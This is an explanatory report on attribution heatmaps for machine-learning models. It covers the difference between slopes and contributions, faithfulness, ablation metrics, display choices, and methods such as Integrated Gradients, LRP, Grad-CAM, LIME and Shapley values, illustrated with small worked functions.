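# Heatmaps of the data a model relies on, and how far they can be trusted as explanations

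## What does an importance heatmap claim, and what would make it correct?

An importance heatmap colours pieces of data by an attribution score, a number for how much a machine-learning model relied on each piece. The pieces can be pixels in a photograph, sentences in a prompt, or examples the model learned from. A radiologist may see a chest X-ray with a red patch over one lung, and a lawyer may see a contract with two sentences shaded next to a chatbot's answer. There are many formulas for the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count dozens from the past decade for model inputs alone, and two formulas often rank the same pixels or words differently. So it helps to decide what the score should measure before asking whether a given heatmap is correct.

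### Models, outputs and slopes

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the loss, a measure of the model's error on a large set of examples, is small. The parameters then stay fixed, and the model turns each new input into an output. An image classifier outputs a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. A heatmap always concerns one such number, for example the score for "gazelle" or the log-probability of a sentence, so the heatmaps for "gazelle" and "grass" can look completely different on the same photograph.

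A pixel's slope is the change in the network's output per unit change in that pixel, measured for a small change while the other pixels stay fixed. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the gazelle score by 0.03, its slope is 3. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one per pixel. Computing it takes little compute, only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so many heatmaps start from it. The simplest ones colour each pixel by its slope. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found these maps noisy, with lit pixels scattered for no visible reason. They left open whether the noise accurately reflected how the network classifies or came from a flaw in using slopes to measure importance.

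### The input and the training set

A model's output depends on its input, such as an image or prompt, and on the training examples that shaped its parameters. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls scoring inputs "feature attribution" and scoring training examples "data attribution", and notes that the two developed in different research fields. In this report, an input heatmap (also known as a saliency map) colours the input, and a training-data heatmap colours training examples or parts of them.

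An input heatmap is about how the output would change if the input were different and the model's parameters stayed the same, whereas a training-data heatmap is about how the output for the same input would change if different training data had led to different parameters. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for the diameter of the moon and it answers "3,475 kilometers". An input heatmap can colour the words "diameter" and "moon" in the question, but not the astronomy page from which the model may have learned the figure, because that page isn't in the prompt.

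### What "relied on" can mean

Even with the data and the output settled, "relied on" has more than one meaning. Take a model with two input features, a and b, and the output

f = 3a + b

and give it the input a = 1, b = 4, so that f = 7. The slope for a is 3 and the slope for b is 1, so a heatmap of slopes shows a as the more important feature. Now set each feature to zero in turn. Without a the output falls from 7 to 4, a drop of 3. Without b it falls from 7 to 3, a drop of 4. A heatmap of drops shows b as the more important feature.

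Neither heatmap contains a mistake. The slopes measure how much the output moves when a feature is nudged, and the drops measure how much of the present output goes away without the feature. Measuring a drop also requires a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", and zero was only one choice. If a is normally 0 and b is normally 3, then resetting each to its normal value lowers the output by 3 for a and 1 for b, so a ranks first again.

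*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with an investment example. Its model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. A spare dollar is better put in the second, which returns almost ten times as much. But if the person starts with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Ancona and colleagues call attributions based on the slope "local" and those based on the contribution "global". Other writers use "global" for a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the same pair "sensitivity" and "saliency", so readers can't rely on the labels to tell which of the two a heatmap shows.

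Slopes and contributions can differ widely in a real network. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a toy model of chaotic weather. They scored its inputs with seven methods. Because they knew the equations, they could also work out from the physics what a slope map and two sorts of contribution map should look like. The slopes had almost no correlation (coefficients from −0.08 to 0.02) with the scores from methods that, in their simplest form, multiply the slope by the input's value. Yet each group's scores were close to the physical reference for what that group measures. This is good evidence that the methods measured different things and weren't just noisy estimates of one thing. However, it comes from a system with three variables and exactly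 known laws, which hardly anyone who uses heatmaps has.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no map with one score per input can answer both questions, even if the requirements for each are weak. This is because a linear model with D inputs has D slopes plus a constant, which is one number more than D scores can hold.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two heatmaps from different methods is correct is usually an ill-posed question. A heatmap can still be wrong, because once the output, the question and any baseline are specified, a score either matches the model's behaviour or doesn't. For example, a map that gave a and b a score of 2 each would be wrong about both the slopes and the drops.

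### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. A heatmap is faithful if its colours match what the model depends on.

Suppose a model trained to detect pneumonia from X-rays learned to rely on a metal mark that the hospital with the sickest patients had left in the corner of its images. A heatmap that colours the corner is faithful to the model, though a doctor will probably think it is broken. If the heatmap coloured the lungs instead, it would be plausible but false, and a doctor who saw only that heatmap would have no way of knowing that the model would fail at another hospital.

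Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither expert judgment nor usefulness to people can test whether a heatmap is faithful to the model's reasoning. People who could tell whether a heatmap matched that reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the heatmap. To show that a useful heatmap can be unfaithful, they imagine a system that colours random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though the maps are designed without regard to how the model reached its answers. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, describe a related problem with photographs of barley. Experts looking for fungus often judge by an overall impression that the grain looks unhealthy,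 so it is unclear which pixels a correct heatmap would colour, and the network may rely on patterns that no expert uses.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is impossible, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. They want faithfulness judged by degree, according to whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. There is still no settled way to measure that degree. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem for that reason.

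### What caused an answer and what supports it

With text, the word "source" is also ambiguous. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the terms "contributive attribution" for identifying the sources that caused an output and "corroborative attribution" for identifying the sources that support it.

Suppose a lease requires 30 days' notice from the tenant and 60 from the landlord, and a chatbot with the lease in its prompt tells a tenant to give 60 days' notice. Corroborative attribution finds nothing, because no part of the lease supports that answer. If the model misread the sentence about the landlord, contributive attribution should point to that sentence, which a person needs to see to correct the answer. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a case of this kind to argue for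 context attribution, which scores the parts of a prompt by how much they led a language model to its response.

A corroborative source supports an answer regardless of which model gave it, so the same astronomy page would support the same answer about the moon from a different model. Worledge and colleagues define contributive sources by comparing the model with the same model trained without the source. The missing page would count as a contributor if the retrained model answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it answered "3,475,000 meters", which means the same as the original answer. In practice, most methods for attributing answers to training data measure the loss on the original wording, and that loss can change even when the meaning of the model's answer doesn't.

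An importance heatmap is by definition a contributive attribution. The citations that many chatbots attach to their answers are mostly corroborative, so a reader who takes them for a record of what the model used is mistaken.

### Ablation and two scores built on it

The usual way to test a contributive claim is ablation, which means removing or replacing a piece of the data and measuring how the output changes. If a sentence led to the response, the response should become less likely without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete sentences and note that replacing them with a placeholder would also work. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares and found that only the larger squares brought out the main subject. Researchers disagree about what ablation measures when the altered input is unlike anything in the model's training data.

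One score built on ablation is the top-k drop. Take the k pieces with the highest attribution scores, remove them all, and measure the fall in the log-probability of the original response:

top-k drop = log p(response, full prompt) − log p(response, prompt without the top k pieces)

If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the drop is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. When two methods score the same prompt, the one with the bigger drop has found pieces that matter more. The top-k drop tests only the brightest part of a heatmap. For k = 1, no method can beat removing each piece in turn and measuring the drop, which takes one model run per piece.

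The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests the whole map. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it for training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues carried it over to prompts. Choose a random subset S of the pieces, keep those, ablate the rest, and record the output f(S). Then add up the attribution scores τ of the pieces that stayed:

g(S) = sum of τᵢ over all pieces i in S

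This sum is the prediction that the heatmap implies for that ablation. After doing this for m random subsets, compare the two lists:

LDS = ρ( f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ) ; g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ) )

Here ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the ablations in the same order as the measured outputs, −1 if they put them in reverse order, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Each subset of a prompt requires one more run of the model, while each subset of training data requires training a new model from scratch. Park and colleagues find 100 to 500 models enough for a good estimate.

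The function f = 3a + b is small enough to try all four subsets, with zero standing for "absent":

| Pieces kept | Measured output | Sum of slopes (3 and 1) | Sum of drops (3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| b only | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| a only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drops get an LDS of 1, while the slopes get 0.8 because they rank "a only" above "b only". Yet the slopes were correct about the effects of nudging. An ablation score measures how well a heatmap predicts the effects of ablation, so a low score can mean either that the map is bad or that it measures something else.

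The LDS formula has two further limits. It compares only rankings, so multiplying every score by ten leaves the LDS unchanged, and a high LDS doesn't justify saying that one sentence mattered twice as much as another. It also adds scores up, which assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of the effects of its members.

### How scores become colours

Turning the scores into a picture takes several more steps, and each one can discard information that a reader would want.

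A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so many methods produce three scores per pixel, which the software has to merge into one. If the scores are 5, −5 and 0, taking their mean gives 0 and leaves the pixel blank, while taking their largest absolute value gives 5 and highlights it. Tětková and colleagues list both rules as common.

A positive score means that the piece pushed the output up, and a negative score means that it pushed the output down. Ancona and colleagues say the usual convention is red for positive and blue for negative. Many displays show absolute values instead, so evidence for "gazelle" looks the same as evidence against it. Dropping the sign can be reasonable for slopes. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background gives negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, so in ordinary photographs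 the sign of a slope is a poor guide to whether the ball counts as evidence. For contributions, the sign usually matters. Dropping signs also makes methods look more alike than they are. In the Lorenz experiment, correlations that had been near zero rose to as much as 0.35 when Higgs and colleagues compared only magnitudes.

Then comes scaling. A common formula, which appears in *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019), is

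scaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Min-max scaling turns signed scores of −6, 0 and 2 into 0, 0.75 and 1. The piece with no effect gets a strong colour, and the piece with the largest effect is blank. A palette with its neutral colour fixed at zero avoids this, and *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, switches to one by default when scores have signs. Scaling each heatmap to its own maximum gives the brightest pixel the same shade in every image, even if its score is a hundred times smaller in one than in another. Tětková and colleagues note this problem and instead scale a whole set of heatmaps by one shared value.

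A few extreme scores can leave the rest of a heatmap almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap scores at the 99th percentile. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) also sets every score below the 80th percentile to the lowest value, which leaves roughly four-fifths of the heatmap blank regardless of what the model did.

Smoothing replaces each score with a weighted average of its neighbours. This makes the heatmap look tidier, but a reader can no longer tell whether the model used a thin line or the whole area around it. *Identifying preflare spectral features using explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a study of signals that come before solar flares, increased the smoothing until its heatmaps matched those of a second method. That method computes its scores on a coarse grid of 22 points and stretches them to full size. Because the smoothing was adjusted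 to make the two methods agree, their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

Last, the software combines the colours with the original image. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) lists several ways to do this, including blending the heatmap with the photograph, masking the least important parts, and scaling the photograph's pixels by the scores. Some methods already multiply by the pixel values when they compute the scores. Smilkov and colleagues warn that sharp edges in the resulting map may come from the photograph. If black has the value 0, a black ball always scores zero, however much the model depends on it.

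How a heatmap is displayed affects how people judge it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether heatmaps lined up with the object in a photograph, and showed the scores as a black-and-white mask, contour lines or continuous colour. The type of display significantly affected the answers. People were also more forgiving of maps that spilled over the edges of the object than of maps that covered too little of it. The task measured plausibility, so the results don't show which display gives readers a more accurate understanding of the model. Under Sarpong and Commey's checklist, researchers report whether the scores are signed or absolute, and whether anyone normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded or recoloured them. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a region scored zero or fell below a percentile cutoff.

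## How is a heatmap over an input computed?

To compute an input heatmap, a user supplies a trained model, one input and the output number to explain, such as the score for "gazelle". Many methods then calculate slopes inside the network, or a modified version of those slopes. Others run the model on altered copies of the input and compare the outputs, so they also work on a model whose parameters the user can't see.

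A function with two features shows how far the results can differ:

f = min(a + b, 1)

A small network takes two features, a and b, and outputs their sum, up to a cap of 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this kind to show where common methods fail. The output is 0 at the baseline a = b = 0 and 1 at a = b = 1. In the second case, either feature alone is enough to reach the cap, so the other is redundant. The same is true of a photograph of two gazelles if the network would be just as confident with either animal alone.

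### Slopes at the input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought gradient heatmaps to deep image classifiers. Their reasoning starts from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to the given image a linear function approximates its score S:

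S(I) ≈ w · I + c

Here I is any image near the given one, w is the gradient at the given image, and c is a constant. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each weight in w and, for each pixel, keep the largest of the three values for its colour channels. Their published maps average the results from ten cropped and mirrored copies of each image.

The user still has to choose which output to use. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The slope of a class's probability with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. A confident model can therefore have slopes near zero even on important pixels, as Sankaran (2026) explains in the university course notes *Saliency Maps*. Simonyan and colleagues used the scores from before the softmax.

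The scores can also level off, which researchers call saturation. In the example function, the sum at a = b = 1 is 2, well above the cap, so a small change to either feature doesn't change the output. Both slopes are 0, so the heatmap is blank, even though the output would be 0 without the two features.

The method called gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. In a linear model, the product is exactly what the feature adds to the score. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the method implicitly uses a baseline of zero. It doesn't help with saturation, since a value of 1 times a slope of 0 is still 0, and its scores can jump. For example, if a unit outputs 0 until x reaches 10 and x − 10 after that, x scores 0 just below 10. At x = 10.01 the unit outputs only 0.01, but x scores 10.01. The difference of −10 is assigned to a constant that no heatmap displays.

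SmoothGrad is a response to the scattered pixels in gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image by amounts too small for a person to see and found that the slopes for a single pixel swung widely, although the network kept classifying the image correctly. They therefore average the map M over n noisy copies of the image x:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × sum of M(x + noise)

The user chooses the noise level and the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They had no correct map to compare against, so they chose these settings by eye, which favours maps that look coherent. Noise can also push a pixel outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains after averaging to such samples, and puts the proportion as high as 12.6%.

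SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, barely changes the result for min(a + b, 1). The function is flat above the cap, and with a noise level of 0.2, only about one copy in 5,000 falls below it, so the average slope is about 0.0002.

Some of the scatter in gradient maps comes from the network rather than the formula. Smilkov and colleagues got cleaner maps by adding noise to the training images. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an algorithm has altered to cause mistakes. They measured the maps' concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and near 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. On a standard set of small photographs, adversarial training raised the index of plain gradient maps from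 0.49 to 0.68 but lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5%. Because this method trains a different model, the tidier map explains that model rather than the original.

### Slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting slopes all the way from a baseline to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of feature i as

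IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [slope of f for feature i at x′ + t(x − x′)] dt

where x is the input and x′ the baseline. As t goes from 0 to 1, the baseline turns into the input along a straight line. With a black baseline, the photograph gradually brightens from black. The integral is the average slope along the way, and the factor in front is the distance the feature has travelled.

In the example, a = b = t along the path. The slope for each feature is 1 while 2t is below 1, and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is 0.5. Each feature changes by 1 along the path, so each gets a score of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

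The two scores add up to 1, which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and Integrated Gradients has it for any network whose slopes are defined almost everywhere:

sum of all scores = f(x) − f(x′)

The scores add up to the change in the output because adding up slopes along a path gives the total change, just as adding up a car's speed over time gives the distance travelled. Sankaran's notes leave out the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Without it, the scores are average slopes, which generally don't add up to the change in the output.

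A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the approximation using completeness. In the example, if the five points are t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only two have a slope of 1, so each feature scores 0.4. The total is 0.8 instead of 1, so the user should add points. The check detects a bad approximation of the integral, but not a badly chosen baseline.

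Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from a list of requirements because they believed that experiments couldn't separate a model's mistakes from a heatmap's. The first requirement is that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this requirement. The second is that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same heatmap, even if their internal structures differ. Adding up gradients along any path from the baseline to the input meets both requirements and gives completeness, meaning that the scores sum to the difference between the two outputs. However, different paths produce different scores. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values.

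They also applied the method to a model that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. Most of the highlighted words were sensible, such as "how many" for a numeric answer. But the name "charles" had pushed the model towards a yes-or-no answer, which they attributed to an accidental correlation in the data.

### Changed rules for the backward pass

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and usually applies a function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. To get the slopes, a computer works backwards from the output to the pixels. At each ReLU, it passes the signal on if the ReLU's input was positive and stops it otherwise.

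Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had traced activity back to the pixels with a different rule, called deconvolution, which passes the signal on only if the signal itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions and called the result Guided Backpropagation:

| Weighted sum in the unit | Signal coming back | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation |
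|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | passes | passes | passes |
| positive | negative | passes | stops | stops |
| negative | positive | stops | passes | stops |
| negative | negative | stops | stops | stops |

Guided Backpropagation takes one backward pass and needs no baseline or noise level. Its maps are sharp enough for a person to make out eyes and fur. But Springenberg and colleagues state that the result isn't a true gradient, so the scores don't measure how a small change to a pixel would affect the output. Because the method drops negative signals, its maps can also miss features that lowered the output. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed maps for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph of both animals, and the two maps were nearly identical. Later experiments with randomised networks gave stronger reasons to doubt the method.

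Guided Backpropagation doesn't solve the saturation problem either. A network can compute min(a + b, 1) as

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

When a = b = 1, the weighted sum in the ReLU is −1, and the signal coming back to it is also −1. Both conditions fail, so a and b score 0.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends back shares of the output instead of slopes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output and call it the relevance of the last unit. Each unit j then divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

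relevance sent from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of input i times its weight, and zⱼ is the sum of these products plus the bias. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 10 and two inputs that contributed 3 and −1, with no bias. The inputs receive 15 and −5, which add up to 10. Repeating this step for every layer carries the relevance back to the pixels in a single backward pass. The total relevance is meant to stay the same from layer to layer, although biases can absorb or add some.

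This rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3 and −2.9 and the relevance to be divided is 10, the inputs receive 300 and −290. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, or subtracts it if the denominator is negative. With a value of 1, the inputs receive about 27 and −26, but these add up to only 0.9, so 9.1 of the relevance is lost. The alpha-beta rule divides the relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, with weights α and β that add up to 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs receive 20 and −10. The first input can therefore receive 300, 27 or 20 from the same unit, depending on the rule.

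Users also apply different rules to different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule, with epsilon set to 1, to the final layer of a network that classifies tissue images, and the alpha-beta rule to earlier layers.

The scores LRP gives a and b depend on how it treats biases. In the network 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), the ReLU outputs 0 and contributes nothing to the final 1, so under the basic rule the constant 1 receives all the relevance, and a and b score 0. Bach and colleagues mention that users can redistribute the relevance assigned to a bias among the unit's inputs. Doing this at both layers gives a and b 0.5 each.

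DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also passes contributions backwards, but it measures each unit's change from its value at a baseline. It satisfies completeness and takes one backward pass once the baseline activations are known. In this example it gives 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different heatmaps to two networks that compute the same function. This is a defect if the user wants to know how the output depends on the input, but somebody studying how a particular network does its calculation may want the heatmap to reflect the network's structure.

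### Grad-CAM

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and late ones to larger structures such as a dog's face. Grad-CAM colours an image by combining the feature maps of one late layer.

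First, a partial backward pass gives the slope of the class score y with respect to every cell of every feature map. Averaging the slopes over the Z cells of map Aᵏ gives that map a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) × sum over cells of ∂y/∂Aᵏ(cell)

The method then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap(cell) = ReLU( sum over k of αₖ × Aᵏ(cell) )

Suppose a layer has two feature maps, one for horns with weight 0.5 and one for wheels with weight −0.2. A cell with values 4 and 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with values 1 and 5 scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5, so it stays blank and looks the same as a cell where neither pattern appeared. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because these probably belong to other objects in the picture. A blank region in a Grad-CAM map may therefore contain evidence against the class.

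In two standard networks, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid of cells. Enlarging the grid to fit a 224 by 224 pixel photograph turns each cell into a 16 by 16 pixel square, and interpolation blurs the edges. The smooth blobs many people associate with heatmaps come from this enlargement. Each cell in such a late layer also responds to a much bigger part of the photograph than the square it colours, so the outline of a blob doesn't reliably show which pixels mattered.

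The main choice is which layer to compute the heatmap from. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes the last convolutional layer as the usual choice, because it is expected to offer the best compromise between meaning and position. Selvaraju and colleagues found that in a deep residual network, the earlier the layer, the less specific the map was to the class.

To test Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region of each map and compared it with the object's true position. The box for the network's top guess was wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps. Grad-CAM is therefore better at finding objects, but this is weak evidence that its maps are faithful, since a network may rely on the background. They also observed that Grad-CAM maps look very similar to occlusion maps, which is more relevant because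 occlusion measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered. Grad-CAM can't be applied to min(a + b, 1), which has no feature maps. But it depends on slopes, so saturation between the chosen layer and the score can also make its weights zero.

Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the enlarged map by a Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail such as a cat's stripes. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, is zero wherever either map is zero, so it omits any relevant pixels that either map omits.

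### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion produces a heatmap without computing slopes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". On a picture of a car, the most active feature map in a late layer responded to the lettering, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. What a network's units respond to therefore may not show what the network relies on.

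The user chooses the size of the square, the distance between positions and the fill colour. Moving a 16-pixel square across a 224-pixel image without overlap takes 14 × 14 = 196 runs of the model, and moving it one pixel at a time takes more than 40,000. How to read the heatmap depends on its colour scale. Zeiler and Fergus coloured each position by the probability that remained when the square covered it, so the important regions have low values, shown in blue.

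Setting a to 0 in the example function gives min(0 + 1, 1) = 1. The output doesn't change, and the same holds for b, so occlusion gives both features a score of 0. The output falls only when both are removed together.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes many pieces at once. The user first divides the input into pieces, such as words or patches of similar pixels. The software creates copies with random pieces missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the outputs by choosing the numbers β that minimise

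sum over copies of π(z) × [ f(z) − β₀ − β₁z₁ − … − βₙzₙ ]²

Each zᵢ is 1 if piece i is present and 0 if it is missing, and βᵢ becomes the piece's attribution score. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The user chooses the pieces, what replaces a missing piece, the number of copies and how quickly π decreases as copies become less similar to the original.

The choice of weighting decides the result for min(a + b, 1). The output is 1 if either or both features are present and 0 if neither is. If all four copies count equally, the best linear fit gives a and b 0.5 each. If the weighting ignores the copy that lacks both features, every remaining output is 1 and both scores are 0. Weightings in between give scores between 0 and 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues make the general objection that nothing guarantees LIME's copies reach beyond the flat part of the function.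 They also note that the method takes a lot of computation for images if every pixel is treated separately, which is why users group pixels.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on how to divide a group's winnings among its members. Start with no pieces present, add them one at a time in some order, and record how much each changes the output when it arrives. A piece's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Written as a formula for n pieces, it is

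φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the output when only the pieces in S are present, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before i.

Two features can be added in only two orders. Whichever of a and b is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each feature's average contribution is 0.5. Shapley values always satisfy completeness, because in every order the changes add up to the difference between the output with all features present and the output with none.

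The exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of pieces grows, because ten pieces have 1,024 subsets and thirty have more than a billion. Sundararajan and colleagues mention an image of 100 by 100 pixels, for which even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the model. SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, is a family of methods that mostly estimate Shapley values with less computation. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear model to copies of the input with missing pieces, as LIME does, but uses the weights that produce Shapley values. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines, and TreeSHAP is for models made of decision trees.

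The user must also decide what v(S) means, since a model usually can't run with some of its inputs missing. Sarpong and Commey describe three options. The software can replace the absent features with values from one baseline. It can replace them with values from many examples and average the outputs, which is the marginal version. Or it can average the outputs over the values the absent features tend to take given the present ones, which is the conditional version. The marginal and conditional versions give the same Shapley values when the features are statistically independent, but can differ otherwise.

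The difference can be large. Suppose a model outputs a and ignores b, and that a and b are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. For an input with a = b = 1, the marginal version assigns 0.5 to a and 0 to b. The conditional version assigns 0.25 to each, because knowing b = 1 is enough to predict that a = 1. A reader who sees b coloured would wrongly conclude that the model uses it. However, the marginal version runs the model on combinations such as a = 1, b = 0, which never occur in the data and where the model may behave erratically.

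### Why redundant evidence can disappear

The methods give the following scores for min(a + b, 1) at a = b = 1, with zero standing for "absent":

| Method | Score for each feature | Typical cost for one image | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | output |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | output |
| SmoothGrad | about 0 | about 50 of each | noise level, number of copies |
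| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 20 to 300 of each | baseline, number of points |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | output |
| LRP | 0 or 0.5 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | rule for each layer, biases |
| Grad-CAM | none | 1 forward and part of a backward pass | layer |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 run per position | patch size, step, fill |
| LIME | 0 to 0.5 | 1 run per copy | pieces, replacement, weighting |
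| Shapley values | 0.5 | 2ⁿ runs if exact, fewer if estimated | pieces, meaning of "absent" |

Gradients and occlusion score each feature by changing it while leaving the others in place. Either a or b alone is enough to hold the output at the cap, so changing just one of them has no effect, and both score zero. These scores correctly measure the effect of a single change, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that the model used neither feature.

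This can easily happen with real data. If a film review calls the acting "terrible" in two sentences, deleting either one may leave the model's prediction unchanged, so both will be blank on the map. A less important word that appears only once may then be the brightest part. One remedy is to remove several pieces together, for example with a patch large enough to cover both gazelles, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

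Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give redundant features nonzero scores because they include situations in which the other feature is partly or wholly absent. But a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that removing the feature would lower the output by 0.5. When either feature alone is enough, removing only a leaves the output unchanged. For the function min(a, b), which is 1 only if both features are 1, the Shapley values at a = b = 1 are also 0.5 each, but removing either feature lowers the output to 0. The same heatmap therefore fits a model that needs only one of two features and a model that needs both. Occlusion distinguishes them because it scores both features 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

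Two methods that satisfy completeness can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(a, b) at a = 1 and b = 3, with a baseline of zero. Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, a is always the smaller of the two, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to a and nothing to b. Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed Integrated Gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

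### How the baseline changes the map

A user can keep the model, the input and the method the same and still get a different heatmap by changing the baseline. These are the Integrated Gradients scores for min(a + b, 1) at a = b = 1 with three baselines:

| Baseline (a, b) | Output at the baseline | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
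| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

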